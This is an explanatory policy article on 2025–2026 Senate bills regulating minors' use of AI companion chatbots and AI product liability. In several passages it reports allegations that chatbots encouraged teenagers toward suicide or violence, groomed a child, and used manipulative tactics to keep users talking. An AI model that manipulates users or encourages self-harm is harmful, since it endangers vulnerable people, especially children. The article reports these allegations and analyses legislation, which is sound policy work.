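# The CHAT Act, the AI LEAD Act and other Senate bills on children and AI chatbots, 2025–2026

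## Which chatbot bills did senators introduce in 2025, and why?

In September and October 2025, US senators introduced three bills in response to reports that AI chatbots had harmed children. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, which simulates friendship, romance, emotional closeness or therapy. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies whose products injure them. The GUARD Act, the best known of the three, would ban companion chatbots for minors. All three bills define a minor as anyone under 18.

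### Companion chatbots and their teenage users

Chatbots date back to ELIZA, which appeared in 1966 and imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and returning scripted replies. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. They can converse about almost anything and adapt to what a user has already told them.

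Some companies build chatbots to be companions. On Character.AI, users talk with characters that they can customize, and the makers of Replika advertise a friend "with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for many tasks, from writing computer code to looking up medical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a report for members of Congress, points out that these chatbots also talk in a conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and often do not avoid emotional or intimate subjects. A teenager can therefore confide in ChatGPT without signing up for a companion chatbot. Anyone writing a law about companion chatbots has to decide whether to define them by the purpose the company built them for or by how they behave.

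Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, and by July of that year people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times worldwide. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, one in three American teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, K-12 Dive reports. That category includes role-play and conversation practice as well as romance and emotional support. Common Sense Media also found that year that 12% of teens used companions for emotional or mental health support. The Congressional Research Service notes that even this figure may include general-purpose chatbots, so the survey is a better guide to what teenagers do with chatbots than to which products they use.

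It is harder to establish whether this is bad for them than how much they use chatbots. In one 2025 study, AI companions briefly relieved users' loneliness over the course of a week, with the biggest drop on the first day. Another study found a loop in which lonelier people spent more time on chatbots and became lonelier still. A third found that several chatbots used tactics to keep the conversation going when users tried to say goodbye, and that these tactics kept users longer than a plain farewell did. Most of what is known comes from short studies like these or from the companies' own disclosures, which can't show what years of use do to someone who starts at 13. The senators who wrote the 2025 bills didn't have that evidence either, but they did have parents who were willing to talk about their own children.

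### Two deaths and a hearing

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent several hours a day with a chatbot on Character.AI, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. His family said the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Character.AI later agreed to a settlement, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, so the case produced no verdict on whether the chatbot caused his death.

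Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. The Record reports that he had used ChatGPT obsessively, and his parents say that it discussed suicide with him. His death poses a different problem for legislators than Setzer's. Setzer was using a service designed for talking to characters, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that students also use for homework, so a law confined to products built for companionship might not cover it.

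On September 16, 2025, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing entitled "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chairs the subcommittee. Three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. Garcia told the senators that her son had spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots". She said the company had designed the characters to seem human, win his trust and keep him engaged at the expense of the people around him. A complaint about design is more useful to lawmakers than one about a single terrible conversation, because a law can regulate design choices before anyone gets hurt.

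Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It asked seven companies how they evaluate the use of their chatbots as companions and what they do to limit harm to minors.

The first of the bills was introduced twelve days before the hearing, so the hearing did not prompt all of them. The GUARD Act is much more closely linked to it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Meta Targeted in Bill to Restrict Chatbots for Kids* (2025) described the bill as following "harrowing testimony" from parents, and several parents spoke at the press conference that launched it.

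### The three bills

Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), or CHAT Act (S. 2714), on September 4, 2025. He had no co-sponsors at introduction, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its central provision would require companies to confirm a parent's permission before letting a minor use a companion chatbot.

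Husted explained his reasons a few days later in a press release, *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2025). He said he wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, with safeguards that help parents keep their children safe. His office cited a Texas case in which, by its account, a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill his parents because they had limited his screen time. It did not cite Setzer or Raine. Husted seems to have regarded companion chatbots as a risky product that a family could still reasonably choose, provided that the parents knew about it and could spot warning signs.

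Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the second bill, the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act (S. 2937), on September 29 for himself and Hawley. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill addresses companies' incentives mainly through a right to sue. It would treat AI systems as products, so that someone harmed by a defective one could take the company to federal court.

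Durbin had previewed the AI LEAD Act at the September hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. He argued that companies had designed chatbots to protect their own profits, and that the threat of lawsuits would make them think about safety while building the product. Hawley compared AI to a toy car. If a defective one breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue the maker, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. The bill covers AI systems in general, and product liability protects adults as well as children. It belongs among the children's bills because of the testimony around it and the families its sponsors had in mind.

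Hawley introduced the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, or GUARD Act (S. 3062), on October 28, and it also went to the Judiciary Committee. Its five original co-sponsors were Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Mark Warner of Virginia and Mark Kelly of Arizona, and Republican Katie Britt of Alabama. Its main provision would ban companion chatbots for minors, even if their parents approve. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hawley told reporters the bill was "very simple" and that no companion chatbot should be aimed at anyone under 18.

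At the launch, the senators talked mostly about money and delay. Hawley said that children's safety should come before the profits of some of the richest companies in history. Blumenthal blamed the industry's lawyers and lobbyists for the lack of safeguards, and Murphy warned that waiting another year would do untold damage. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* records an exchange that helps explain why Hawley backed two bills within a month. A reporter asked about letting families sue, which the GUARD Act as introduced did not do. Hawley replied that Congress needed other ways of enforcing the rules and had more to do, and Blumenthal agreed. The AI LEAD Act would let families sue, though it covers a much larger class of products.

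The day after the launch, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats, a voluntary step toward the ban. This weakens any claim that such a restriction is unworkable, but the company's policy does not bind competitors, and the company can reverse it.

The main choice is between parental consent and prohibition, since a right to sue could be combined with either. In an April 2026 letter quoted by Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), families who had testified backed the GUARD Act over proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". They had a newer bill in mind, but part of their objection also applies to the CHAT Act. Although Husted's bill puts legal duties on companies, it still leaves parents to judge whether a particular chatbot is safe, and they may know very little about the product.

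The February edition of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes only these three Senate bills on chatbots and minors. By June, Steptoe had added two more, from Edward Markey and Ted Cruz, both introduced in 2026.

### How a bill moves through the Senate

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Many bills never get past this referral, because the committee's chair decides which bills to take up and is not required to take up any. If the chair schedules the bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote. A majority can then report the bill, which means sending it to the full Senate.

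Reporting a bill places it on the Senate's calendar, which makes it available for a floor vote but does not set a date. The majority leader largely controls the schedule. A bill that nobody opposes can pass in minutes by unanimous consent. If even one senator objects, the leader may have to spend days of floor time on it and find 60 votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it.

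According to the tracking site Bill Sponsor, the GUARD Act was introduced and referred to committee on October 28, 2025. The committee voted to report the bill on April 30, 2026, and it reached the calendar on May 11. Congress Docket's *CHAT Act* page lists only one date, September 4, 2025, for both the bill's introduction and its referral.

The bills went to different committees because they would be enforced differently. The CHAT Act went to Commerce, which oversees the FTC, because it would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice for the FTC and state attorneys general to pursue. The GUARD Act would create criminal penalties and give the Justice Department a role, and the AI LEAD Act would create a new kind of federal lawsuit. Both went to Judiciary, which handles crime and the federal courts. The sponsor's own committee does not determine where a bill goes. On the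 same day as the AI LEAD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill on testing advanced AI systems, and the Senate sent it to Commerce.

Still, the choice of enforcer matters politically because it largely determines who controls the bill's next step. Durbin and Hawley sit on Judiciary and could press for a markup there. Hawley said in October 2025 that he had already discussed the GUARD Act with its chairman, Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Husted's bill depended on Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Commerce. Roll Call described Cruz as an advocate of "light-touch" regulation of AI and Hawley as a counterweight to him within the party.

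Each of these bills will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. This applies even to a bill that a committee has reported unanimously. A sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress under a new number, and it starts over with referral to a committee.

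## What would the CHAT Act require, and how does it differ from the GUARD Act?

The CHAT Act's consent rule and the GUARD Act's ban both depend on companies identifying which users are minors and on the law defining which chatbots count as companions. Critics have objected to both steps.

### The CHAT Act's rules

The Senate text of the CHAT Act covers any AI system whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, companionship, therapy, or other "interpersonal or emotional interaction." Its rules would apply to anyone who owns, operates or offers such a chatbot to people in the United States, with no exemption for small companies.

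Every user, including adults, would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until they verified each user's age with evidence such as an identity document, not just a birth date. New users would go through the same check at sign-up. The bill would allow any commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". Sparzynski and Frei (2025), in *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, call that standard vague because it doesn't specify which technologies qualify or how much they may intrude on privacy.

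When the check shows that a user is a minor, the company would have to link the account to a parental account that it has also verified. It would then need verifiable parental consent, meaning a parent's permission that it has taken steps to confirm is real. It would have to tell the parent immediately about any conversation involving suicidal ideation, and block the minor from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication. Parents cannot waive that block. Because it applies to the whole chatbot rather than to particular messages, a company that wants teenage customers would probably have to build them a separate version.

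The bill sets a low threshold for alerting a parent. It defines suicidal ideation as any dialogue in which a minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide, however serious or passing. Companies would have to monitor conversations for it and show both the minor and the parent how to reach the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Sen. Jon Husted's office says any user who mentions self-harm would see the Lifeline notice. But the bill defines suicidal ideation only for conversations with minors, so a company could argue that these requirements don't cover suicidal adults.

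All users would see a popup at the start of a conversation, and at least every 60 minutes after that, telling them they are not talking to a human.

The FTC would enforce these rules with the penalties already in the FTC Act. State attorneys general could sue for court orders, damages or restitution, though not while the FTC has a case pending against the same company over the same violation. Families could not sue under the bill.

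The bill also contains a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it shows that it relied in good faith on the age information the user provided, complied with FTC guidance, and reasonably and consistently followed accepted standards for age verification. A company that met all three conditions would probably not be liable if a 15-year-old passed its age check with her older sister's driver's license.

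However, the safe harbor protects a company from liability for "a violation of this Act", which is broader than a mistake about someone's age. A company that failed to alert a parent might try to use it, and its chances would depend largely on the FTC's guidance on alerts. The FTC could not sue over a breach of the guidance alone, but a company that ignored the guidance would lose the safe harbor. The guidance is due 180 days after enactment and the law takes effect after a year, so companies would have about six months to adapt.

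### The two versions of the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act that Hawley introduced in October 2025 would have required accounts and age checks for almost every AI chatbot, although its ban applied only to companion chatbots. Hawley later proposed a narrower text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). The committee reported a narrowed version to the full Senate in May 2026. That version requires accounts and age checks only for companion chatbots, which it also redefines.

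| | CHAT Act | GUARD Act as introduced (October 2025) | GUARD Act as reported (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies offering chatbots whose primary purpose is simulated personal interaction | Companies offering almost any AI chatbot; the ban applies to chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated companionship | Companies offering almost any AI chatbot to the public; the ban applies to chatbots that behave like companions |
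| **Whose age is checked** | Every companion chatbot user | Every user of almost any AI chatbot | Every companion chatbot user |
| **What a minor may do** | Use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, except sexually explicit ones | Use other chatbots after an age check, but no companions | Use other chatbots without an age check, but no companions |
| **Disclosures** | Not human: at the start and at least every 60 minutes | Not human: at the start and every 30 minutes. No professional services: at the start and regularly | Not human: at the start. No professional services: at the start and regularly |
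| **Who enforces** | FTC and state attorneys general | US Attorney General; state attorneys general, for court orders only | Same as introduced |
| **Penalties** | Those in the FTC Act | Up to $100,000 per violation | Up to $250,000 per violation |
| **State law** | No provision | Leaves state laws alone if they protect users at least as well | Same as introduced |
| **Effective date** | One year after enactment | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |

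Under the reported text of the GUARD Act, as printed by the U.S. Senate, a chatbot qualifies as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two tests. The first is that it keeps responding with apparent affection or attachment, or takes part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Under the CHAT Act, the company's purpose in building the chatbot decides whether it qualifies, but the GUARD Act's definition does not include purpose.

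The dollar figures in the table apply to both civil and criminal cases. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties from a company that skipped age checks or let minors use AI companions. As introduced, the bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. The reported version narrows this offense to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into such acts, and keeps a separate offense for sexual content involving minors.

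Neither bill contains a preemption clause, which would let federal law override state law. Sparzynski and Frei warn that under the CHAT Act, developers could face conflicting duties in different states, and small companies might struggle to afford compliance. A preemption clause would make compliance simpler, but it could also override stronger protections that states have already passed.

### One teenager and three chatbots

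A 15-year-old whose mother is happy for her to use chatbots might talk to a character on a companion app, confide in ChatGPT when she is miserable, and ask a shop's service bot where her parcel is.

Under the CHAT Act, a minor could use a companion app once a parent had set up a verified account and consented, provided that the chatbot did not engage in sexually explicit communication. If the minor mentioned self-harm, the parent would be notified immediately. Both versions of the GUARD Act would bar minors from companion apps, even with a parent's consent.

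ChatGPT is harder to classify. People use it to write code and do homework, so OpenAI could argue that simulating personal interaction is not its primary purpose. The Congressional Research Service's description of general-purpose chatbots supports that view. It says people may use them for emotional interactions, but companies did not design, market or train them for that. If a court agreed, the CHAT Act would not apply to ChatGPT, and OpenAI would not have to get consent for the girl to use it or alert her mother.

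Critics, however, read the bill broadly. On September 16, 2025, thirteen organizations led by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA) sent the Commerce Committee a letter, *S. 2714, the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (TPA Coalition, 2025). They argued that any chatbot that converses like a person simulates "interpersonal" interaction, so the bill would cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and perhaps Apple's Siri and characters in video games. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, reads the bill just as broadly.

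The word "primary" weakens this reading. One of the signers also made the argument in the Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act*, which omits "primary purpose" when it quotes the definition. Still, a company can't be sure how a court would rule, and a cautious one might require parental consent before a teenager could ask ChatGPT about algebra.

Under the GUARD Act as introduced, the girl would have to prove her age before using ChatGPT for anything. OpenAI would then have to block her if it had designed ChatGPT to "encourage or facilitate" simulated emotional interaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that this wording would easily cover ChatGPT.

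Under the reported version, whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on how it responds when she confides in it. If it responds like a sympathetic friend, it may count as one, and OpenAI would have to check its users' ages and exclude minors. If it keeps some distance and suggests that she talk to someone she trusts, OpenAI has a better case that the rules don't apply. This definition is more likely than the CHAT Act's to reach a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot. But a company may not know in advance whether the law applies, because the same chatbot can behave differently from one conversation to the next.

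On an ordinary reading, the CHAT Act does not cover a shop's chatbot, because the bot exists to serve customers, but the TPA Coalition claims that it might. The House version, H.R. 7218, removes the doubt by exempting customer-service chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House definition, as the service quotes it, also lacks the word "interpersonal", on which the coalition's reading depends.

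Both versions of the GUARD Act exempt a chatbot that gives only contextualized replies and can't respond outside a narrow purpose. A simple parcel-tracking bot would qualify. A shop bot running on a large language model might respond on any subject, so under the original bill a customer could have needed an account and an age check to ask it about a parcel. The reported text requires these only for companion bots. In its response to the narrowed bill, EFF worries that a service bot built to recognize frustration and respond with empathy could still count as a companion. A single apology about a late delivery seems unlikely to make a bot a companion, but the text contains no blanket exemption for customer service.

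### Identity checks and proof of parenthood

The TPA Coalition's main objection to the CHAT Act is that age verification would create stores of sensitive data that hackers could steal. It cites TeaOnHer, an app for sharing dating stories, where journalists found exposed records in about ten minutes, including links to photos of users' driver's licenses. Sparzynski and Frei cite a breach of ID photos that users had given Discord to verify their ages. They also describe two companion apps that exposed the intimate conversations and content of 400,000 users. That leak contained no identity documents, but a similar leak might include them if the law required age verification.

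Industry ties are a reason to read the letter with some care. The R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* names R Street among the groups involved. But Stop Child Predators also signed the letter, and the breaches it cites did happen.

Husted's office replies that the bill limits data collection to what is completely necessary. That would reduce the damage from a breach but not remove the risk, because companies could still keep the data they need for compliance records. The GUARD Act has more detailed safeguards, such as encryption and a ban on sharing or selling the data. It also requires companies to re-verify users periodically, which EFF points out means they must either keep the data or collect it repeatedly.

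The privacy objection applies most strongly to the original GUARD Act, which would have required age checks for users of nearly every chatbot. The reported version also lets companies rely on checks that a bank, app store or phone's operating system has already made. This could spare users handing over another document, but EFF objects that it still ties access to a person's real-world identity and that millions of Americans lack current government ID.

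Age checks also raise a constitutional question. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, said the GUARD Act's requirement violates constitutional rights. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, notes that courts have been receptive to such laws. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. It later declined to block a Mississippi law during an appeal. That law requires social media companies to verify ages and get parental consent for children. It is closer to the CHAT Act than the Texas law is, but the Court's decision to leave it in effect during the appeal didn't settle whether it is constitutional. Chatbot conversations also cover a much wider range of lawful speech than pornography sites do.

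The case for checking ages is that other safeguards may fail without it. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, points out that a rule protecting only users the company knows to be minors will miss most children who lie about their age. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device, and that apps be required to check for it. This needs no identity documents, but it doesn't protect children whose parents never set the flag, and those may be the parents who know least about chatbots.

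The CHAT Act also raises a problem that the GUARD Act avoids, because companies must establish that the person giving consent is the child's parent. The TPA Coalition argues that this would inevitably require more intrusive data on both the parent's identity and legal guardianship. The bill requires a verified parental account but does not define "parental" or say what counts as proof. The FTC could fill this gap in its guidance, perhaps with a fairly undemanding method, but that would make it easier for an older friend to pose as a parent.

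Federal law already requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13. Many companies bar those children to avoid the trouble of getting consent, EFF notes in a critique of the CHATBOT Act, a later bill built on parental consent. If companies responded to the CHAT Act the same way, its consent rule would in effect ban many teenagers from their chatbots.

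### When a parent will be told

According to PolicySoup's *S. 2714 (119th) Bill Overview*, a page on a bill-summary site, one possible drawback of the CHAT Act is that teenagers may stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they know it will alert their parents. The GUARD Act does not require chatbots to alert parents, so this objection does not apply to it.

Debates over parental consent for therapy are the nearest comparison. In CBS News' *Lawmakers Debate Bill To Allow Teens To Get Therapy Without Parental Consent*, a 13-year-old tells Colorado legislators about a friend who was ready to take her own life and blamed her parents. A mother replies that parents can't help with a problem they don't know about. The National Youth Rights Association's *Idaho Law Prevents Minors from Accessing Suicide Hotline without Parent Consent* cites a 2023 study by Choe and colleagues, which found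 that teenagers who felt able to confide in their parents were less likely to develop or continue suicidal thoughts. If so, many of the CHAT Act's alerts would go to parents whose children least wanted to confide in them. None of this evidence concerns chatbots, and it can't show how many teenagers would hide suicidal thoughts because of the alerts.

The argument for alerting parents is that they can't act on a danger they don't know about. Nhando writes that the parents in the chatbot lawsuits had no idea what was happening. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody alerted his parents. His case is a strong argument for an alert, but he was using ChatGPT, which the CHAT Act may not cover. If it doesn't, a teenager could easily avoid the alert by sharing thoughts of self-harm with a general-purpose chatbot instead of a companion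 app.

Lawmakers could soften the CHAT Act's parental notification rule without dropping it. A document from the Alaska Legislature describes a bill that would let teenagers aged 16 or older have five therapy sessions before anyone contacted a parent. The CHAT Act has no such delay, and it makes no exception for a child who says a parent is hurting her.

### Consent or a ban?

Critics of the GUARD Act object that its ban ignores how much teenagers differ. EFF complained that the original bill treated seven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds alike. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that a 13-year-old differs from a 16-year-old, that even two 16-year-olds can differ from each other, and that parents should decide. In its criticism of the narrowed bill, EFF gives the example of an isolated teenager whose family wants her to practice social interaction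 with a chatbot.

At the committee's April 2026 meeting, Hawley called the bill "targeted" and "tailored" and stressed that companies could still offer chatbots suited to children's ages, according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. His public defense mostly addresses the fear that teenagers will lose every chatbot, and does not explain why a mature 17-year-old with a willing parent should lose access to companion chatbots.

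The CHAT Act accounts for differences in maturity only through the parent's decision. A parent can refuse consent at 13 and give it at 16, but the bill sets the same rules for both ages, including the alerts. EFF thinks requiring parental consent is also wrong for older teenagers. In its critique of the CHATBOT Act, it notes that a 17-year-old needs no federally required permission to borrow a library book or search Google. But the comparison suits homework questions better than companion apps, which hold conversations and encourage users to continue them.

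How well consent works also depends on how closely parents keep watch afterwards. The HSA Coalition supports the CHATBOT Act, but in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026) it concedes that even family accounts depend on "the vigilance of parents and family". Count on Mothers, which backs the CHAT Act, reports that 97% of American mothers want the federal government to make technology companies prevent and reduce harm to minors. Mothers who want this regulation do not necessarily want to judge the products themselves.

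Parental consent makes more sense if some teenagers can use companion chatbots safely and others can't, because a parent is better placed than Congress to tell them apart. A ban makes more sense if the design itself is likely to harm most minors, because consent from a parent who has never used the product wouldn't protect them. The short studies available so far cannot show which is true, and neither bill would require the long-term research that might.

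## What would the AI LEAD Act let families do?

The AI LEAD Act would let families sue AI companies in federal court. They already sue under state law, but the companies argue that a chatbot isn't a product and that its output is protected speech. The Act would treat chatbots as products, but it could not settle whether their output is protected speech, because Congress can't override the First Amendment.

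### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In a negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the company is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, gives the example of Toyota's sticky accelerator pedals. A driver can't inspect every part of a car, so the law puts the cost of a bad pedal on the manufacturer, which is better placed to find the fault and insure against it.

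Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, and they have been even more reluctant to treat words as one. In 1988, two people ate wild mushrooms that a guidebook had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability might cover a book's paper and print but not its ideas. Other courts rejected suits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and on an Ozzy Osbourne song. Tone, who works for a free-speech group, puts a chatbot's replies in the same category as the mushroom guide's text.

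Tone acknowledges that a mushroom guide, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have months of conversations with one reader. He therefore also compares chatbot responses to advice from a stranger, for which courts have also refused to impose liability. But the case he cites concerned "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties", a description that doesn't fit a suicidal 14-year-old well.

Plaintiffs suing Google over the suicide of a man who used Gemini take the opposite view, arguing that its outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). EFF warns that if this were right, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. EFF argues that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of the chatbot's creators and users, and that users have a right to receive information.

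The best-known ruling on these questions came in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes her analysis on that point as "cursory."

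Conway was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so her ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she did not definitively hold that the app is a product. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised that defense again later.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

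By August 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers, Tone reports. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A California state court is handling many of the ChatGPT suits together.

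The AI LEAD Act would define every AI system as a product, so families would not have to persuade each court that it is one. The bill's findings state that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". That statement would not bind a judge deciding a constitutional question, and companies could still argue that a particular claim punishes them for speech.

Defendants might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says that calling AI systems products rules out this defense. But the bill never mentions Section 230, and an explicit exception would be safer for plaintiffs. Without one, plaintiffs would probably argue that a chatbot's replies are not content posted by another user, an argument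 Nhando considers plausible.

### Four grounds for suing a developer

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make a developer liable if the claimant proved any one of these:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made an express warranty, meaning a specific claim or promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
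- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it, in a foreseeable way.

The fourth ground is strict liability, so a developer could be liable even if it had been careful. On every ground, the claimant would also have to show that the failure was a proximate cause of the harm, which roughly means that it led to the harm directly enough for the law to hold someone responsible.

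For a claim of careless design, she would need to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. She would not need to prove this if the court found the actual design "manifestly unreasonable". She might also avoid the requirement by showing that the product broke a safety law, or by relying on circumstantial evidence of a defect. The text ties the alternative-design requirement to the first ground and not to the fourth, so a lawyer would probably plead both. The developer would answer that the requirement covers any product that is "unreasonably dangerous" because of its design, since the clause containing the requirement also uses those words.

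This could make the bill's first ground harder to prove than some existing state claims. Adam Raine's parents, suing in California, argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test does not require proof of an alternative design. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections, so a family could often bring both federal and state claims.

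### Deployers, terms of service and deadlines

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, such as a tutoring company that licenses another firm's chatbot for its pupils. The company would be liable as a developer if it changed the chatbot's purpose or design in a way the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the chatbot.

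Otherwise, the court would have to release the tutoring company from the case on request, as long as the developer was part of the case and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the tutoring company could owe everything the developer would have owed. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but that wouldn't help much if the developer was bankrupt. To make foreign developers easier to sue, the bill would require them to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

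Developers and deployers could not use their terms of service to make users give up rights under the bill, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This would probably invalidate clauses that force users into private arbitration or forbid class actions. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. A court could award damages and reasonable attorney fees, which matters to a family that couldn't otherwise afford a long case against a large company.

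A claimant would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not start until they turned 18, so someone injured at 14 could sue until at least their 22nd birthday. This delay applies only to a suit "brought by that person", so it may not cover a parent suing over a child's death.

The bill would apply to any suit filed on or after the day it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, but not to suits already filed.

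### A parent's case

Suppose a 16-year-old boy dies by suicide after confiding in a general-purpose chatbot for months, and his mother sues the developer under the AI LEAD Act. She would not have to show that the company built the chatbot as a companion, because the bill covers all AI systems.

On design, her lawyers would look for a safeguard that the company could have used. The Raine complaint suggests what they might find. According to Nhando, it alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged some of Adam's messages for self-harm with more than 90% confidence, and that before releasing the model he used, the company had removed a feature that automatically ended such conversations. A company that had built a safeguard and then removed it would struggle to argue that using it was impossible.

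She would still have to show that the safeguard would have made the product safer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, while his family says he could easily get around those messages. A developer might call experts to testify that cutting off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation is more dangerous than continuing to refer him to a crisis line, and a jury could reasonably agree or disagree.

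To win a claim for failure to warn, the mother would need to prove that the company knew or should have foreseen the risk, and that a reasonable warning could have reduced it. Developers would not have to warn about dangers that are "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. But if the user is under 18, the bill presumes that the danger was not obvious. A company could try to rebut that presumption, so National Law Review goes a little too far when it describes the defense as unavailable against minors.

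She would also have to connect the missing warning to her son's death. He might have clicked past a notice on his screen. A notice sent to her might have worked better, but only if the company knew how to reach her.

She might also have a warranty claim. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. They accuse it of creating a false impression of safety, partly through age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A parent could argue that such a rating was a promise that the app was suitable for her son, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept an age rating as an express warranty.

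Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that many things influence a suicide, and the company would ask about depression, bullying, trouble at home and whatever else the boy had been reading. The chat logs would show what he wrote and how the chatbot replied, perhaps up to his last hour, but not what he would have done without the chatbot.

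The bill would allow a jury to infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That condition is harder to meet for a suicide than for a toaster fire.

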